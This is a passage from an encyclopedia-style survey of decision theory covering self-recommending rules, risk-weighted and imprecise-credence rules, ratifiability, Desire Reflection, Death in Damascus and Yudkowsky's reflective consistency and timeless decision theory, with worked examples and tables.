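There is no best strategy here, because stopping one piece later is always slightly better. Meacham handles such cases by letting a rule permit any option within some tiny margin of the value that the options approach, here 1. Many strategies that stop after finitely many pieces fall within that margin. The strategy that CDT's followers actually carry out is worth −9, far outside the margin. The same reasoning applies to EDT, since Eve's decision about one piece is no evidence about the rest.

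### The Binding Principle

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne held instead that Eve gets into trouble with the apple because she cannot bind herself to a future course of action. In their view, this inability is not a defect of reason, though it leaves people open to exploitation in some situations. Meacham calls the underlying idea the Binding Principle. It holds that if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result does not count against the theory.

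Being able to bind oneself here means having extra options rather than extra willpower. If the evidential agent has such options before she sees the transparent boxes, EDT tells her to bind herself to taking only box B. The predictor foresees this, and her expected payoff rises to $990,000. Likewise, when Satan offers Eve the first piece, she can bind herself to accepting only a finite number. In both cases, following the rule now leads to an outcome as good as any other rule could offer by the same standard. Meacham concludes that both CDT and EDT are self-recommending if we test only agents who can bind themselves.

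He nevertheless rejects the principle, because a problem with binding options is a different problem from one without them. He compares it with a proposed defence of CDT in a story about a man who must go to either Damascus or Aleppo, while Death waits in whichever city the man is reliably predicted to choose. As soon as the man settles on one city, CDT favours the other. The difficulty tends to disappear if he can let a coin decide, and his chance of survival rises to 50% if Death cannot foresee how the coin will land. But this defence does not help if the man has no coin. Similarly, the reply that Eve would have been safe if she could have bound herself shows only that she would have been safe in a different situation.

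Meacham accepts a weaker principle. If no rule could avoid a bad result without binding, then it's no fault in a particular rule that it fails to. This does not protect CDT or EDT, because he can construct a rule that avoids both bad results. His "cohesive" decision theory tells an agent to act on the comprehensive strategy s that maximises

CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) · iu(w)

where ic and iu are her initial credences and utilities, and ic(w : s) can take either a causal or an evidential form. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do at the start, though she needs no rope and need not have made any plan. She doesn't ignore what she has learned since, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different evidence. Cohesive theory permits Eve to stop after finitely many pieces. In its evidential form, it tells the agent in front of the transparent boxes to take only box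 B.

Many people will consider that second verdict a drawback, since she can see the extra $1,000. Meacham admits another drawback: under the theory, the alcoholic should go to the bar. Critics have also asked why anyone should choose acts that seem reasonable by their initial credences but not by their current ones. Meacham replies that this objection begs the question if "reasonable" already means maximising expected utility by current credences.

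The formula above also does not fit his definition of self-recommendation, which is meant for rules that depend only on current credences, current utilities and available acts. He therefore offers a second version, which uses the agent's current utilities and averages over what she now thinks her initial credences might have been.

Meacham concludes that a failure of self-recommendation counts against a rule and is a reason to look at others, but that CDT or EDT might still be the best rule overall.

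### Pettigrew's higher-order decision

Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, goes further and argues that no self-undermining theory can be correct. His dissatisfaction with arguments from sure loss led him to the subject. One of his examples is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Suppose an agent first chooses between a certain 1 unit of utility and a gamble that yields 3 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't. She then chooses between another certain 1 and a gamble that yields 3 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. If she follows maximin, she takes the certain 1 both times, for a total of 2. The two gambles together would have given her 3 in any weather.

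Pettigrew thinks this proves little, because it describes one special sequence of choices and maximin might make up for its poor results there by doing well elsewhere. To weigh good results in some problems against bad results in others, we need a decision rule, and the only one that does not beg the question is the rule under examination. His test also involves only a single decision, so a time-slice theorist cannot dismiss a failure as poor coordination between a person's earlier and later selves.

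In the test, an agent doesn't yet know which decision problem she will face. She has credences about the possible problems and about the state of the world, and must choose in advance how she will decide. In the 2023 draft, her options are whole decision theories. The revised treatment by Pettigrew and colleagues, published online in *Theory and Decision* in October 2025, uses what they call picking strategies, each of which selects one option from every problem she might face. For instance, she might be leaving instructions for a stockbroker without knowing which stocks will be on offer. The value of a strategy, given a problem and a state of the world, is the utility of the option it selects.

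Expected utility theory passes this test. Write μ(D) for her credence that she will face problem D, p(w) for her credence in state w, and s(D) for the option that strategy s selects in D. If there are finitely many problems and states, the expected utility of s is

EU(s) = Σ μ(D) · [ Σ p(w) · u(s(D), w) ]

where the first sum runs over problems and the second over states. The part in square brackets is the expected utility of the option that s selects in problem D. A follower of expected utility theory makes this number as large as it can be in every problem. Since the weights μ(D) are never negative, no other strategy can have a larger total. Pettigrew and colleagues also prove a converse. If another strategy does equally well, it must select options with the highest expected utility in every problem she might face, except perhaps in a set of problems to which she gives no credence.

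The proof holds for any credences about the problems and the states. It holds even if learning which problem she faces gives her evidence about the world, provided that she conditionalizes on what she learns. But it assumes, as Leonard Savage's formulation of expected utility theory does, that the state of the world is independent of the option she takes.

The result does not conflict with Satan's Apple, because Pettigrew's agent will face one problem with finitely many options, while Eve faces an endless series of choices that together determine whether she stays in Eden.

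### Risk-weighted theory

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory is one of the main rivals that Pettigrew examines. It allows an agent to give extra weight to bad outcomes, or to good ones, beyond what their probabilities warrant. To apply it, list the possible utilities of an option from worst to best as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Its risk-weighted value is

x₁ + r(P(at least x₂)) · (x₂ − x₁) + … + r(P(at least xₙ)) · (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)

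where r is a function that expresses her attitude to risk. It rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the value is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², she is averse to risk. She then values a fair coin toss for 3 or nothing at 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and prefers a certain 1.

Pettigrew gives a small example in a blog post, *Self-recommending decision theories*. An agent with r(p) = p² will face one of two problems, which she thinks are equally likely. She also thinks the two states of the world are equally likely, whichever problem she faces.

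| Problem | Option | State 1 | State 2 | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 3 | 6 | 3.75 |
| First | B | 2 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Second | C | 4 | 19 | 7.75 |
| Second | D | 7 | 9 | 7.5 |

Her rule selects A in the first problem and C in the second. Before she knows which she will face, a strategy of picking A and C gives her a one-in-four chance each of 3, 4, 6 and 19. A strategy of picking B and D gives her equal chances of 2, 7, 8 and 9. Their risk-weighted values are:

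- A and C: 3 + (3/4)² × 1 + (1/2)² × 2 + (1/4)² × 13 = 4.875
- B and D: 2 + (3/4)² × 5 + (1/2)² × 1 + (1/4)² × 1 = 5.125

By her own rule, then, she does better to adopt a strategy that goes against the rule in both problems. The main reason is how the rule weights the 19. If she were sure of facing the second problem, her chance of getting the 19 would be 1/2, which the rule squares to give a weight of 1/4. When she is unsure which problem she will face, the chance is 1/4 and the weight is 1/16. Halving the probability therefore cuts the weight to a quarter. In expected utility theory it would only halve the weight, so her ranking of the options could not change.

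Two problems make a narrow test, and Pettigrew does not rest his case on them. In his 2023 draft, he supposes that the agent will face a problem with two options and two states, with all utilities between 0 and 1 equally likely. He considers risk functions of the form r(p) = pᵐ. An exponent above 1 makes her averse to risk, an exponent below 1 makes her seek it, and an exponent of exactly 1 gives expected utility theory. With a credence of 0.3 in the first state, he finds:

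| Exponent of the agent's own rule | Exponents of the rules she ranks above it | Does she rank expected utility theory above it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | between 0.5 and 1.1 | Yes |
| 0.7 | between 0.7 and 1.03 | Yes |
| 1 | none | It is her own rule |
| 1.5 | between 1.05 and 1.5 | No |
| 2 | between 1.2 and 2 | No |

So both kinds of agent would prefer to have a less extreme attitude to risk. The risk-seekers would also rather use expected utility theory than their own rule, but the risk-averse agents would not.

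This shift towards risk neutrality depends on which decision problems the agent expects. Pettigrew also considers an agent who knows only that she will be able to buy a bet at some price. For several ways of spreading her credence over the possible prices, an agent with exponent 2 ranks exponent 2.1 above her own, so she would prefer to be more risk-averse. These findings come from calculations for particular functions, and Pettigrew has no proof that every risk function other than the neutral one fails to recommend itself. Pettigrew and colleagues later extended the calculations to a wider range of credences and distributions of utilities, and in each case they found that the agent would prefer a slightly different exponent.

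Their paper adds an argument that covers any theory that permits Allais preferences and whose verdicts depend only on the probabilities and utilities of outcomes. Suppose an agent might be offered a choice between two investments. The safe one pays £1 million. The risky one pays £5 million, or nothing if a certain company goes bust. She thinks there is a 1 in 11 chance that the company will go bust, and an 11% chance that she will be offered the choice.

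In the first case, she receives £1 million if nobody offers her the choice. An instruction to pick the safe investment then guarantees her £1 million, while an instruction to pick the risky one gives her a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. People with Allais preferences favour the safe instruction. In the second case, she receives nothing if nobody offers her the choice. The safe instruction then gives her an 11% chance of £1 million and the risky one a 10% chance of £5 million, and the same people favour the risky one.

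But when she faces the choice, her rule gives the same answer in both situations, since the money she would have received otherwise is no longer relevant. If that answer is the risky investment, it conflicts with the instruction she prefers in the first situation, and if it is the safe one, it conflicts with the instruction she prefers in the second. If she is indifferent, adding a pound to the risky payoffs should break the tie and bring back the conflict. The argument shows that every such rule is self-undermining for some beliefs about what lies ahead, but not that those beliefs are common. The figures of 11% and £1 million were picked to produce the conflict.

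### Rules for imprecise credences

Some philosophers think a person's degrees of belief are often too vague to express as single numbers. They represent her beliefs with a set of credence functions, which might assign rain values from 0.2 to 0.6. An option then has a range of expected utilities, and there are several rules for choosing among options.

| Rule | When it forbids an option |
|---|---|
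| Midpoint expected utility | An alternative has higher expected utility by the credence halfway between her lowest and highest |
| Global dominance | An alternative's lowest expected utility is above this option's highest |
| Γ-maximin | An alternative has a higher lowest expected utility |
| Γ-maxi | An alternative is better in its lowest or highest expected utility and no worse in the other |
| E-admissibility | Every function in the set ranks some alternative above it, though perhaps not the same one |
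| Maximality | Every function in the set ranks the same alternative above it |

Pettigrew reported in the 2023 draft that only the first of these, midpoint expected utility, always recommends itself. It does so because it is expected utility theory with a particular credence, which is also why defenders of imprecise credences rarely like it. Each of the other rules fails for at least some sets of credences, because its users would rank midpoint expected utility above it. Global dominance forbids so little that, for some sets, even the highest expected utility of using it is below the lowest expected utility of using the midpoint rule.

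Pettigrew and colleagues revised part of this verdict. They still find that Γ-maximin undermines itself, and they show it with a version of a puzzle due to Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent is equally likely to face either of two choices about a ball drawn from the urn:

| Choice | Option | Red | Black | Yellow |
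|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1E | £10 | £0 | £0 |
| First | 1F | £1 | £11 | £1 |
| Second | 2E | £11 | £1 | £11 |
| Second | 2F | £0 | £10 | £10 |

In the first choice, 1E is worth £3.33 whatever the mix of black and yellow, while 1F might be worth as little as £1. In the second, 2F is worth £6.67 whatever the mix, while 2E might be worth only £4.33. Γ-maximin therefore selects 1E and 2F. But before she knows which choice she will face, the strategy of picking 1E and 2F has an average payoff of £5 whatever the colour of the ball, while the strategy of picking 1F and 2E has an average payoff of £6. Γ-maximin therefore recommends against the only strategy that follows it in both choices.

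E-admissibility permits all four options when she considers each choice separately. It permits 1E because some function in her set gives black a probability of 7/30 or less, and 2F because some function gives it 13/30 or more. No single function does both, so E-admissibility forbids the strategy of picking 1E and 2F. It permits picking 1E and 2E, which is best by a function that gives black a low probability. Maximality also forbids the pair 1E and 2F here, since every function ranks 1F and 2E above it. In general, an agent who follows either rule can find a permissible strategy by choosing one credence function from her set and maximising expected utility by it in every problem. So neither rule undermines itself in the way Γ-maximin does.

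The two studies disagree largely because they differ in how they handle cases where a rule permits more than one option. In the 2023 draft, a tie-breaker unrelated to the agent's credences determined her choice. The later paper considers each way of choosing separately, and finds that the rule permits some of them but often doesn't permit others, such as picking at random. E-admissibility is therefore self-recommending, under the conditions described there, if the term means that a rule permits at least one way of following it. It often fails the stricter definition that Meacham's wording suggests, on which the rule must permit every way of following it. Pettigrew and colleagues leave open how far a version that always permits its own use would differ from a view on which people may adopt any of several precise credences and then maximise expected utility.

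### Passing too easily

Maximin passes the test despite its poor result in the rain and dry gambles. Suppose some other rule had a better worst case than maximin across all the problems an agent might face. In the problem where maximin gives the agent its worst result, the other rule must select an option whose every outcome is better than that result. But maximin would then have ranked that option above the one it selected, which is a contradiction. So no rule has a better worst case than maximin, and maximin is permissible by its own standard.

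The proof lends maximin little support. Pettigrew points out that if utilities run from 0 to 1, the agent might face a problem in which both options yield 0 in some state. Every rule then has a worst case of 0, so maximin permits her to use any of them. He also describes a stricter version of maximin that forbids an option if another is at least as good in every state and better in some. This version also permits its own use.

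A rule that permits every option also passes the test, because it permits every choice of rule, including itself. Pettigrew accepts that such a rule is plainly wrong, so he uses the test only to eliminate theories. A strict rule such as expected utility theory has many more ways to fail, so it is more surprising that it passes.

Pettigrew leaves it open whether CDT and EDT pass his test, because his theorem assumes that states are independent of options, and the two theories differ only where that assumption fails. In their discussion of Newcomb's problem, Pettigrew and colleagues allow that a causal theorist should pay, before the prediction, for a pill that turns her into a one-boxer. They do not treat this as the fault they find in risk-weighted theory. The pill gives her a better problem later, whereas the stockbroker's instructions don't change which stocks are on offer or what they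 will pay. Meacham's definition has no such exemption, and EDT fails it in the case with transparent boxes because the agent's strategy is evidence about what the boxes will contain.

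## Ratifiability and Desire Reflection: whether a choice survives being made

Academic decision theorists also speak of stability, but usually of a single choice rather than the rule behind it. A choice is stable if it still looks best to the agent once she has settled on it. The test matters because her decision can be evidence about the situation she is in.

Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its standard form, introduced ratifiability because of Newcomb's problem. Skyrms reports in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that such cases convinced Jeffrey that the act with the highest expected utility, conditional on its being performed, is not always the best. Jeffrey proposed asking whether an act is ratifiable, meaning that it is optimal supposing the agent has decided on it.

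Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, gives a causal version. Write δA for the decision to do A, and K for a causal situation the agent might be in. The value of any act B, on the supposition that she has decided on A, is

U(B | δA) = Σ cr(K | δA) · u(B, K)

and A is causally ratifiable if U(A | δA) is at least as high as U(B | δA) for every alternative B. She judges all her options, including the ones she has turned down, by the beliefs she would have after deciding on A.

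In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate Predictor, an agent who has decided to take only box B is 99% sure that it is full. Given that belief, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If she has decided to take both boxes, taking both is still worth $1,000 more, so two-boxing is ratifiable. Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, which ruled out every plan without a coin in the betting case above, requires choices to be ratifiable.

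### Death in Damascus

In some problems no option passes. The best-known example comes from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), in which a man must go to Damascus or Aleppo. Death fills in an appointment book weeks ahead, using highly reliable predictions, and the man dies if and only if the book correctly states where he will be.

Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let the prediction be right 99% of the time for each city. The table gives the causal expected utility of each option after he has made up his mind:

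| He has decided on | Value of Damascus | Value of Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Damascus | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Aleppo | 0.99 | 0.01 |

As soon as he settles on one city, he prefers the other. Meacham calls this decision instability, and defines it as a case in which, conditional on each available act, some other act has higher expected utility.

EDT avoids the problem because it values each city only on the supposition that the man goes there, so it never makes the comparison. Both cities come out at 0.01. According to the online encyclopedia entry *Death in Damascus*, an evidential agent thinks he is doomed either way and picks the city where he would spend his last days more comfortably.

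### Deliberation as a search for equilibrium

A causal agent could calculate once and act on the result. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* describes a man who thinks there is a 0.01% chance that he would travel to Aleppo. He is therefore 99.99% sure that staying in Damascus would be fatal, so he flees to Aleppo. The entry objects that this rests on a false calculation of expected utility, because by the time he has saddled his camel, he no longer has the beliefs that made Aleppo look safe.

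Skyrms proposed a model in which the agent keeps calculating. She begins with credences about what she will end up doing, and then repeats two steps:

1. She works out the causal expected utility of each act from her current beliefs. She also works out the "status quo", which is the average of these utilities weighted by her credence that she will perform each act.
2. She becomes more confident that she will perform acts that are better than the status quo and less confident that she will perform those that are worse. She then adjusts her beliefs about the world to match.

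The agent stops deliberating when another round would change nothing. This state is called a deliberational equilibrium. As an example of a rule for the second step, Joyce gives one that multiplies the credence in each act by the act's utility and divides the result by the status quo, with utilities scaled so that the lowest is zero.

Suppose the man in Damascus starts with a credence of 0.4 that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that Death will be in Aleppo is then 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.402, so going there is worth 0.598 and staying is worth 0.402. The status quo is worth 0.4804. His new credence that he will go to Aleppo is 0.4 × 0.598 / 0.4804, or about 0.498, and after one more round it is within 0.0001 of 0.5. At 0.5 the two cities are equally good, so he has no reason to change his credence again.

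Arntzenius shows that an equilibrium always exists if there are finitely many acts and situations and the agent revises her credences continuously, meaning that small changes in them never cause sudden jumps. He thinks an ideally rational person would already be in equilibrium, without having to revise her credences step by step, and that if there were several equilibria, she would be in one with the highest utility.

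Evidential agents can deliberate too, and according to the tickle defence, this leads them to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Jeffrey and the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that once an agent knows her own final beliefs and desires, her act gives her no further evidence about what the Predictor did. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains why Skyrms found this insufficient. In Skyrms's model, the act stops being evidence only as she becomes certain of what she will do. While she is undecided, it is still strong evidence, which draws her towards one-boxing, and she can settle at an equilibrium where she is not certain that she will take both boxes. Huttegger argues that other plausible models of deliberation remove this obstacle, though not in every decision problem.

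### Desire Reflection

Ratifiability compares an agent's view before and after she decides. Arntzenius's principle of Desire Reflection compares her view at any two times. He models it on a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, which says that a person's credence in a proposition should equal the credence she expects to have in it later. Write Des₁(X) for how desirable X is to her now, and Des₂(X) for how desirable it will be to her at a later time. Desire Reflection requires that

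Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X))

where E₁ is the average of the values she might later assign, weighted by her present credences.

Desire Reflection permits foreseeable changes of taste. A person may like bananas today and know that she will like oranges tomorrow. She violates the principle if she now wants a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that in the morning she will want an orange for that lunch. Arntzenius needs only a weaker version, Weak Desire Reflection, which says that learning new evidence and conditionalizing on it should not by itself produce a violation. He argues that you should follow the advice of a friend who shares your values and starting beliefs and has learned something he may not reveal, and that a better-informed future self is in the same position as this friend.

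He then argues that EDT violates even the weak version. Mary faces a small Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing, with a predictor who is right 90% of the time. She types her choice into a computer and sees what is in the boxes before anyone carries it out. By then she is no longer completely sure what she typed. When she chooses, one-boxing has an expected value of $9 under EDT and two-boxing $2. After she looks, two-boxing is worth exactly $1 more, whatever she finds, so she knew in advance that her ranking would reverse.

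Under CDT, the values do not shift in this way, because CDT weights each situation by the agent's unconditional credence, and the average of the credences she expects to have later equals her current credence. The conditional credences that EDT uses need not average out in this way. One forum exchange later linked Desire Reflection to reflective consistency, although Arntzenius's principle compares values over time and does not refer to alternative rules.

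Schwarz's blog post *Desire Reflection* argues that the principle is too strong, using a case without a predictor. A lottery ticket costs $1 and gives Mary a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Because of an administrative error, she has a 0.0001 chance of winning without a ticket. She buys one. Later, having forgotten whether she did, she learns whether she won. Whether she won or lost, she will hope that she didn't buy a ticket, since she would be a dollar richer. She can foresee this, but buying was still plainly right. The post defends a different principle, that the desirability of X, given that the agent will later assign it the value x, should already be x. EDT satisfies this principle.

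The lottery case is a counterexample to Desire Reflection as a general requirement, but it weakens the argument from Newcomb's problem less. Mary's lottery result depends causally on whether she bought a ticket, while in Newcomb's problem the contents of the boxes are fixed before the choice. Arntzenius's most general result for CDT covers only information about the world before the act. A version of Desire Reflection restricted to such information would still count against EDT.

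### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Arntzenius gives a second case in which an evidential agent's preferences reverse, and this time she loses money. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game against the Red Sox. Before every game Mary must take one of two bets:

| Bet | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| On the Yankees | wins $1 | loses $2 |
| On the Red Sox | loses $1 | wins $2 |

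Betting on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70 and betting on the Red Sox is worth −$0.70, so with no further information both theories favour the Yankees. But just before she bets, a perfect predictor of her choices and the games tells her whether she will win or lose.

Suppose she follows EDT. If the predictor says she will win, a bet on the Yankees is worth $1 to her and a bet on the Red Sox $2. If the predictor says she will lose, the bets are worth −$2 and −$1. She backs the Red Sox in both cases. Over ten games, in Meacham's version, she can expect to win once, lose nine times and finish $7 down. A causal agent ignores the announcement, because it describes nothing that affects the game. She backs the Yankees every time and can expect to finish $7 up.

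Arntzenius takes the case to count against EDT and against the complaint that causal theorists end up poor, because if predictable poverty refutes a theory, it refutes EDT too. The evidential agent also violates Weak Desire Reflection here. She prefers to bet on the Yankees before the announcement, but knows that she will prefer the Red Sox after it, whatever she hears. She would therefore commit in advance to betting on the Yankees.

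The argument depends on two assumptions about the causal agent. The first is that she divides the possibilities by which team wins. If she divided them into "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", the Red Sox bet would look $1 better in both cases, and she would lose money as the evidential agent does. Arntzenius rules this division out because its parts are correlated with her choice of bet. The second assumption, which he states in a footnote, is that she has no opinion about which bet she will take. If she were sure that she would back the Yankees, she would infer from hearing "you will lose" that the Red Sox were going to win, and she would want to switch. Her choice would then be unstable, much like the man's in Damascus.

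### Whether instability is a defect

Arntzenius thinks instability is a real problem for CDT. In an example he takes from Andy Egan, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 to Johnny if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, since he would die. Not pressing is worth 0. Johnny thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, so pressing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. But only a psychopath would be likely to press the button. Once Johnny decides to press, his credence that he is a psychopath rises to 90%, and pressing is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89. If he decides not to press, he becomes sure that he is not a psychopath and wishes he had decided to press.

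Johnny satisfies Weak Desire Reflection, because the values of pressing after each decision, weighted by the probability of that decision, still average 8.9. But he regrets whatever he decides. Arntzenius concludes that CDT must also require a rational agent's credences about her own acts to be in equilibrium.

Joyce replies that CDT already contains this requirement. A blackjack player who may look at her face-down card for free should look before she asks for another, even though she could calculate the odds without looking. Similarly, an agent should not act on her first calculation if its result is evidence about what her acts would cause. Joyce applies this to another of Egan's cases, where an agent is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −30 and holding fire is worth 0. A brain lesion makes people more likely to shoot and also makes them miss.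 If her initial credence that she has the lesion is 0.2, shooting has an expected value of 2. Noticing that shooting looks good makes her more confident that she will shoot, and so more confident that she has the lesion. She reaches equilibrium when that credence is 0.25 and both options have an expected value of 0.

Joyce holds that at that point she may do either. She knows that she will regret her choice, but she doesn't yet know whether the regret will be warranted. She thinks there is a 25% chance that shooting is the mistake, which would leave her 30 units worse off, and a 75% chance that holding fire is, which would leave her 10 units worse off, so the expected losses are equal. On this view a foreseen regret matters only if it lowers the act's expected utility now, as when an expert warns someone that she will regret eating a very hot pepper. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986)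 likewise presents a version of Death in Damascus in which the rational choice is not ratifiable.

Joyce also discusses a case by the philosopher Anil Gupta that shows a ratifiable option can be a bad one. People inclined to smoke cigars would be slightly better off smoking cigarettes, and people inclined to smoke cigarettes would be slightly better off smoking cigars, but both groups would be much worse off not smoking. People inclined to abstain are best off abstaining. Abstaining is therefore the only ratifiable option, but someone who is almost sure she is a smoker would be foolish to choose it for that reason.

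Joyce's position becomes counterintuitive when the correlations are extreme. Even if 99.9% of people with the lesion shoot and only 0.1% of those without it do, he says that a fully informed agent is indifferent between shooting and holding fire, because almost everyone who holds fire has passed up a certain hit. Many people feel strongly that shooting would be wrong. Joyce suggests that they are treating holding fire as the safe default, which is a known source of error in judgments about risk.

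William Harper instead proposed choosing the best of the ratifiable options and allowing mixed acts, such as letting a coin decide. If Death cannot predict the coin, a man who has decided to toss it thinks each city equally dangerous, so he has no reason to change his mind. Paul Weirich notes in an abstract on PhilArchive that this proposal requires mixed strategies to be freely available, and Meacham's objection that a man without a coin faces a different problem also applies here. Arntzenius avoids the need for a coin by treating a mixed decision as the set of credences an agent has about her acts when she finishes deliberating. He admits that this is odd, because decision theory would then assess those credences and no longer determine which act is rational.

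Gibbard and Harper thought nothing needed repair, writing in a passage Meacham quotes that "the strangeness lies in the cases". Levinstein and Soares disagree in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, calling such problems fatal to both CDT and EDT and offering a new theory to replace both theories.

### Stable choices and self-recommending rules

A decision rule can give ratifiable choices without recommending itself. In Newcomb's problem, the causal agent makes a ratifiable choice when she takes both boxes at one o'clock. But at nine, before the Predictor examines her, CDT recommends the patched rule over itself.

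The man in Damascus shows that the converse also fails. Suppose that the man could choose his decision rule before Death fills in the book, and that no rule could make him unpredictable. He has a 1% chance of surviving whether his rule sends him to Damascus or to Aleppo. CDT will send him to one or the other, so it does no worse than any alternative. He will wish he had chosen the other city, but he has no reason to want a different rule.

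That changes if he must decide at every step. Meacham describes a version by the philosopher Reed Richter in which the man stands tired and thirsty in the desert, an hour from either city. Nightfall is five hours away, and jackals will eat him if he is still outside then. Following CDT, he walks towards one city until he begins to think that Death is waiting there, then turns back towards the other, and keeps switching until only an hour is left. He can foresee all of this. By CDT's own measure, he would have done better to follow a rule of picking one city and walking straight there, since he would have been no more likely to die and would have spent the other four hours in a tavern.

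## Reflective consistency in Yudkowsky's decision theory and its successors

Yudkowsky's 2010 definition counts a decision algorithm as reflectively inconsistent if someone who uses it "wishes she possessed a different decision algorithm." The man who wanders between Damascus and Aleppo until nightfall, for example, has reason to wish for a different one.

The clearest example is an AI that can rewrite its own source code. It uses its current decision algorithm to predict how well it would do with other algorithms, and if it would prefer one of them, its current algorithm is reflectively inconsistent. This preference is sufficient even without the ability to switch, so people who cannot change how they decide can also be reflectively inconsistent.

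Yudkowsky wrote that he had never seen a formal framework for comparing the expected utility of abstract algorithms. He could therefore demonstrate reflective inconsistency only in particular problems, by working out what each algorithm would choose and what its user would receive. CDT is reflectively inconsistent in Newcomb's problem, and EDT is in Newcomb's Soda. Before drinking the soda, an evidential agent would prefer an algorithm that will choose vanilla ice cream, but she knows that EDT will choose chocolate.

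Many philosophers treat the two problems as having the same structure, since in both the agent's choice is evidence about a million dollars that it cannot affect. Yudkowsky replies that the problems differ in what an agent would commit to in advance. Before the Predictor acts, both causal and evidential agents would commit to one-boxing, but neither would ever commit to chocolate. Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. Three of them chose one box, and all four settled on vanilla, though one said chocolate at first. He admits that the sample is small, but it suggests that some people new to these problems choose what they would have committed to beforehand.

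### The Alphabetical Box

Yudkowsky does not think every reflectively inconsistent agent is irrational. In his Alphabetical Box problem, a superintelligence offers a mother box A, which holds $1,000, and box B, which holds $2,000. It will kill her three-year-old daughter unless she picks box A, and does so because A comes first in the alphabet. The superintelligence monitors her thoughts, so picking box A in order to save the child will not work.

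A human might be unable to comply. An AI with access to its own code could add a one-time exception that makes it choose alphabetically without considering the consequences. If it cares enough about the child, it will prefer the edited algorithm, so maximising expected utility is reflectively inconsistent here. Yudkowsky does not count this against maximising expected utility, and he would think less of an algorithm that refused to make the edit.

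One can construct a similar threat against the users of almost any rule. If a single such problem were enough to show that a rule is irrational, hardly any rule would survive. Yudkowsky notes that the rule of always taking the alphabetically first option might. An agent who follows it will also choose her decision theory alphabetically, and he knows of none that comes before "alphabetical". A rule that ignores consequences therefore passes the unrestricted test when rules that consider them fail.

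### Problems that depend only on the decision

Yudkowsky's remedy is to count only problems he calls decision-determined. One specifies a problem by describing a mechanism that computes what each agent receives. In a decision-determined problem, the mechanism may refer to what the agent chooses, or will choose, in a decision she definitely faces at some point. It may not refer to anything else about her, such as her algorithm, genes or name.

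The agent's choice enters Newcomb's problem twice, once when the Predictor fills box B or leaves it empty and once when she takes her boxes. How she reaches that choice doesn't matter, so someone who takes only box B because of the alphabet does as well as someone who reasons her way to it. In the Alphabetical Box, the outcome depends on how the mother reaches her decision, so Yudkowsky sets it aside. The method also matters in Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem, because the predictor leaves the box empty if he expects the agent to toss a coin.

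Yudkowsky's restriction applies to the mechanism that determines outcomes, so it is not enough that people who chose alike have always fared alike. Suppose that everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month. Everyone who took B happened to carry a certain gene, and people without it would have been ill for only a day after taking B. From the record, only the choice of vaccine seems to matter, but the mechanism also depends on genes.

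He also defines a narrower class, action-determined problems, in which the mechanism refers only to acts that the agent has already performed. No algorithm does better than CDT in this class, so a CDT agent who faces only such problems is reflectively consistent. Newcomb's problem is not in this class because the Predictor responds to a choice that the agent has not yet made. Causal theorists can object to being judged by the wider class, since they hold that the Predictor rewards irrationality.

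Yudkowsky defends the wider class with Parfit's stranded traveller. Before trusting the traveller, the driver tries to predict whether he will pay, because the driver wants his reward and not because he has a grudge against rational people. If a blush reveals the traveller's intention even slightly, CDT miscalculates the value of being someone who pays. Real drivers may also respond to a traveller's nerves or mistaken beliefs about himself, so Yudkowsky says such cases show "decision-contamination" rather than being strictly decision-determined.

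Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Gloria to show what consistency would involve in the wider class of decision-determined problems. She knows the mechanism of every such problem she faces, works out what each type of decision leads to, and makes the decision with the best result. No other agent can systematically do better on these problems, so Gloria never wishes for another algorithm. But Yudkowsky only stipulates that she can work out what each type of decision leads to, and doesn't explain how anyone could calculate this.

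Timeless decision theory (TDT) is Yudkowsky's attempt at such a procedure. In his 2009 post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he proposes that an agent choose as though she controlled the output of the abstract computation she carries out, wherever else it occurs. He compares this to two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that both multiply 123 by 456. Anyone who sees 56,088 on one display knows what the other displays, although neither calculator affects the other. An agent's choice and an accurate prediction of it are linked in a similar way, so TDT recommends one-boxing. It also recommends chewing the gum, because that choice is not linked in this way to having a gene for throat abscesses.

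The post claims reflective consistency for TDT only in problems where payoffs depend on the type of decision and not on the algorithm. A commenter tested this claim with a Prisoner's Dilemma between AIs. Two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 0. The user must submit an AI to play against others that run TDT. The TDT agents know the submitted AI's source code, but each thinks it is equally likely to be facing that AI or another TDT agent.

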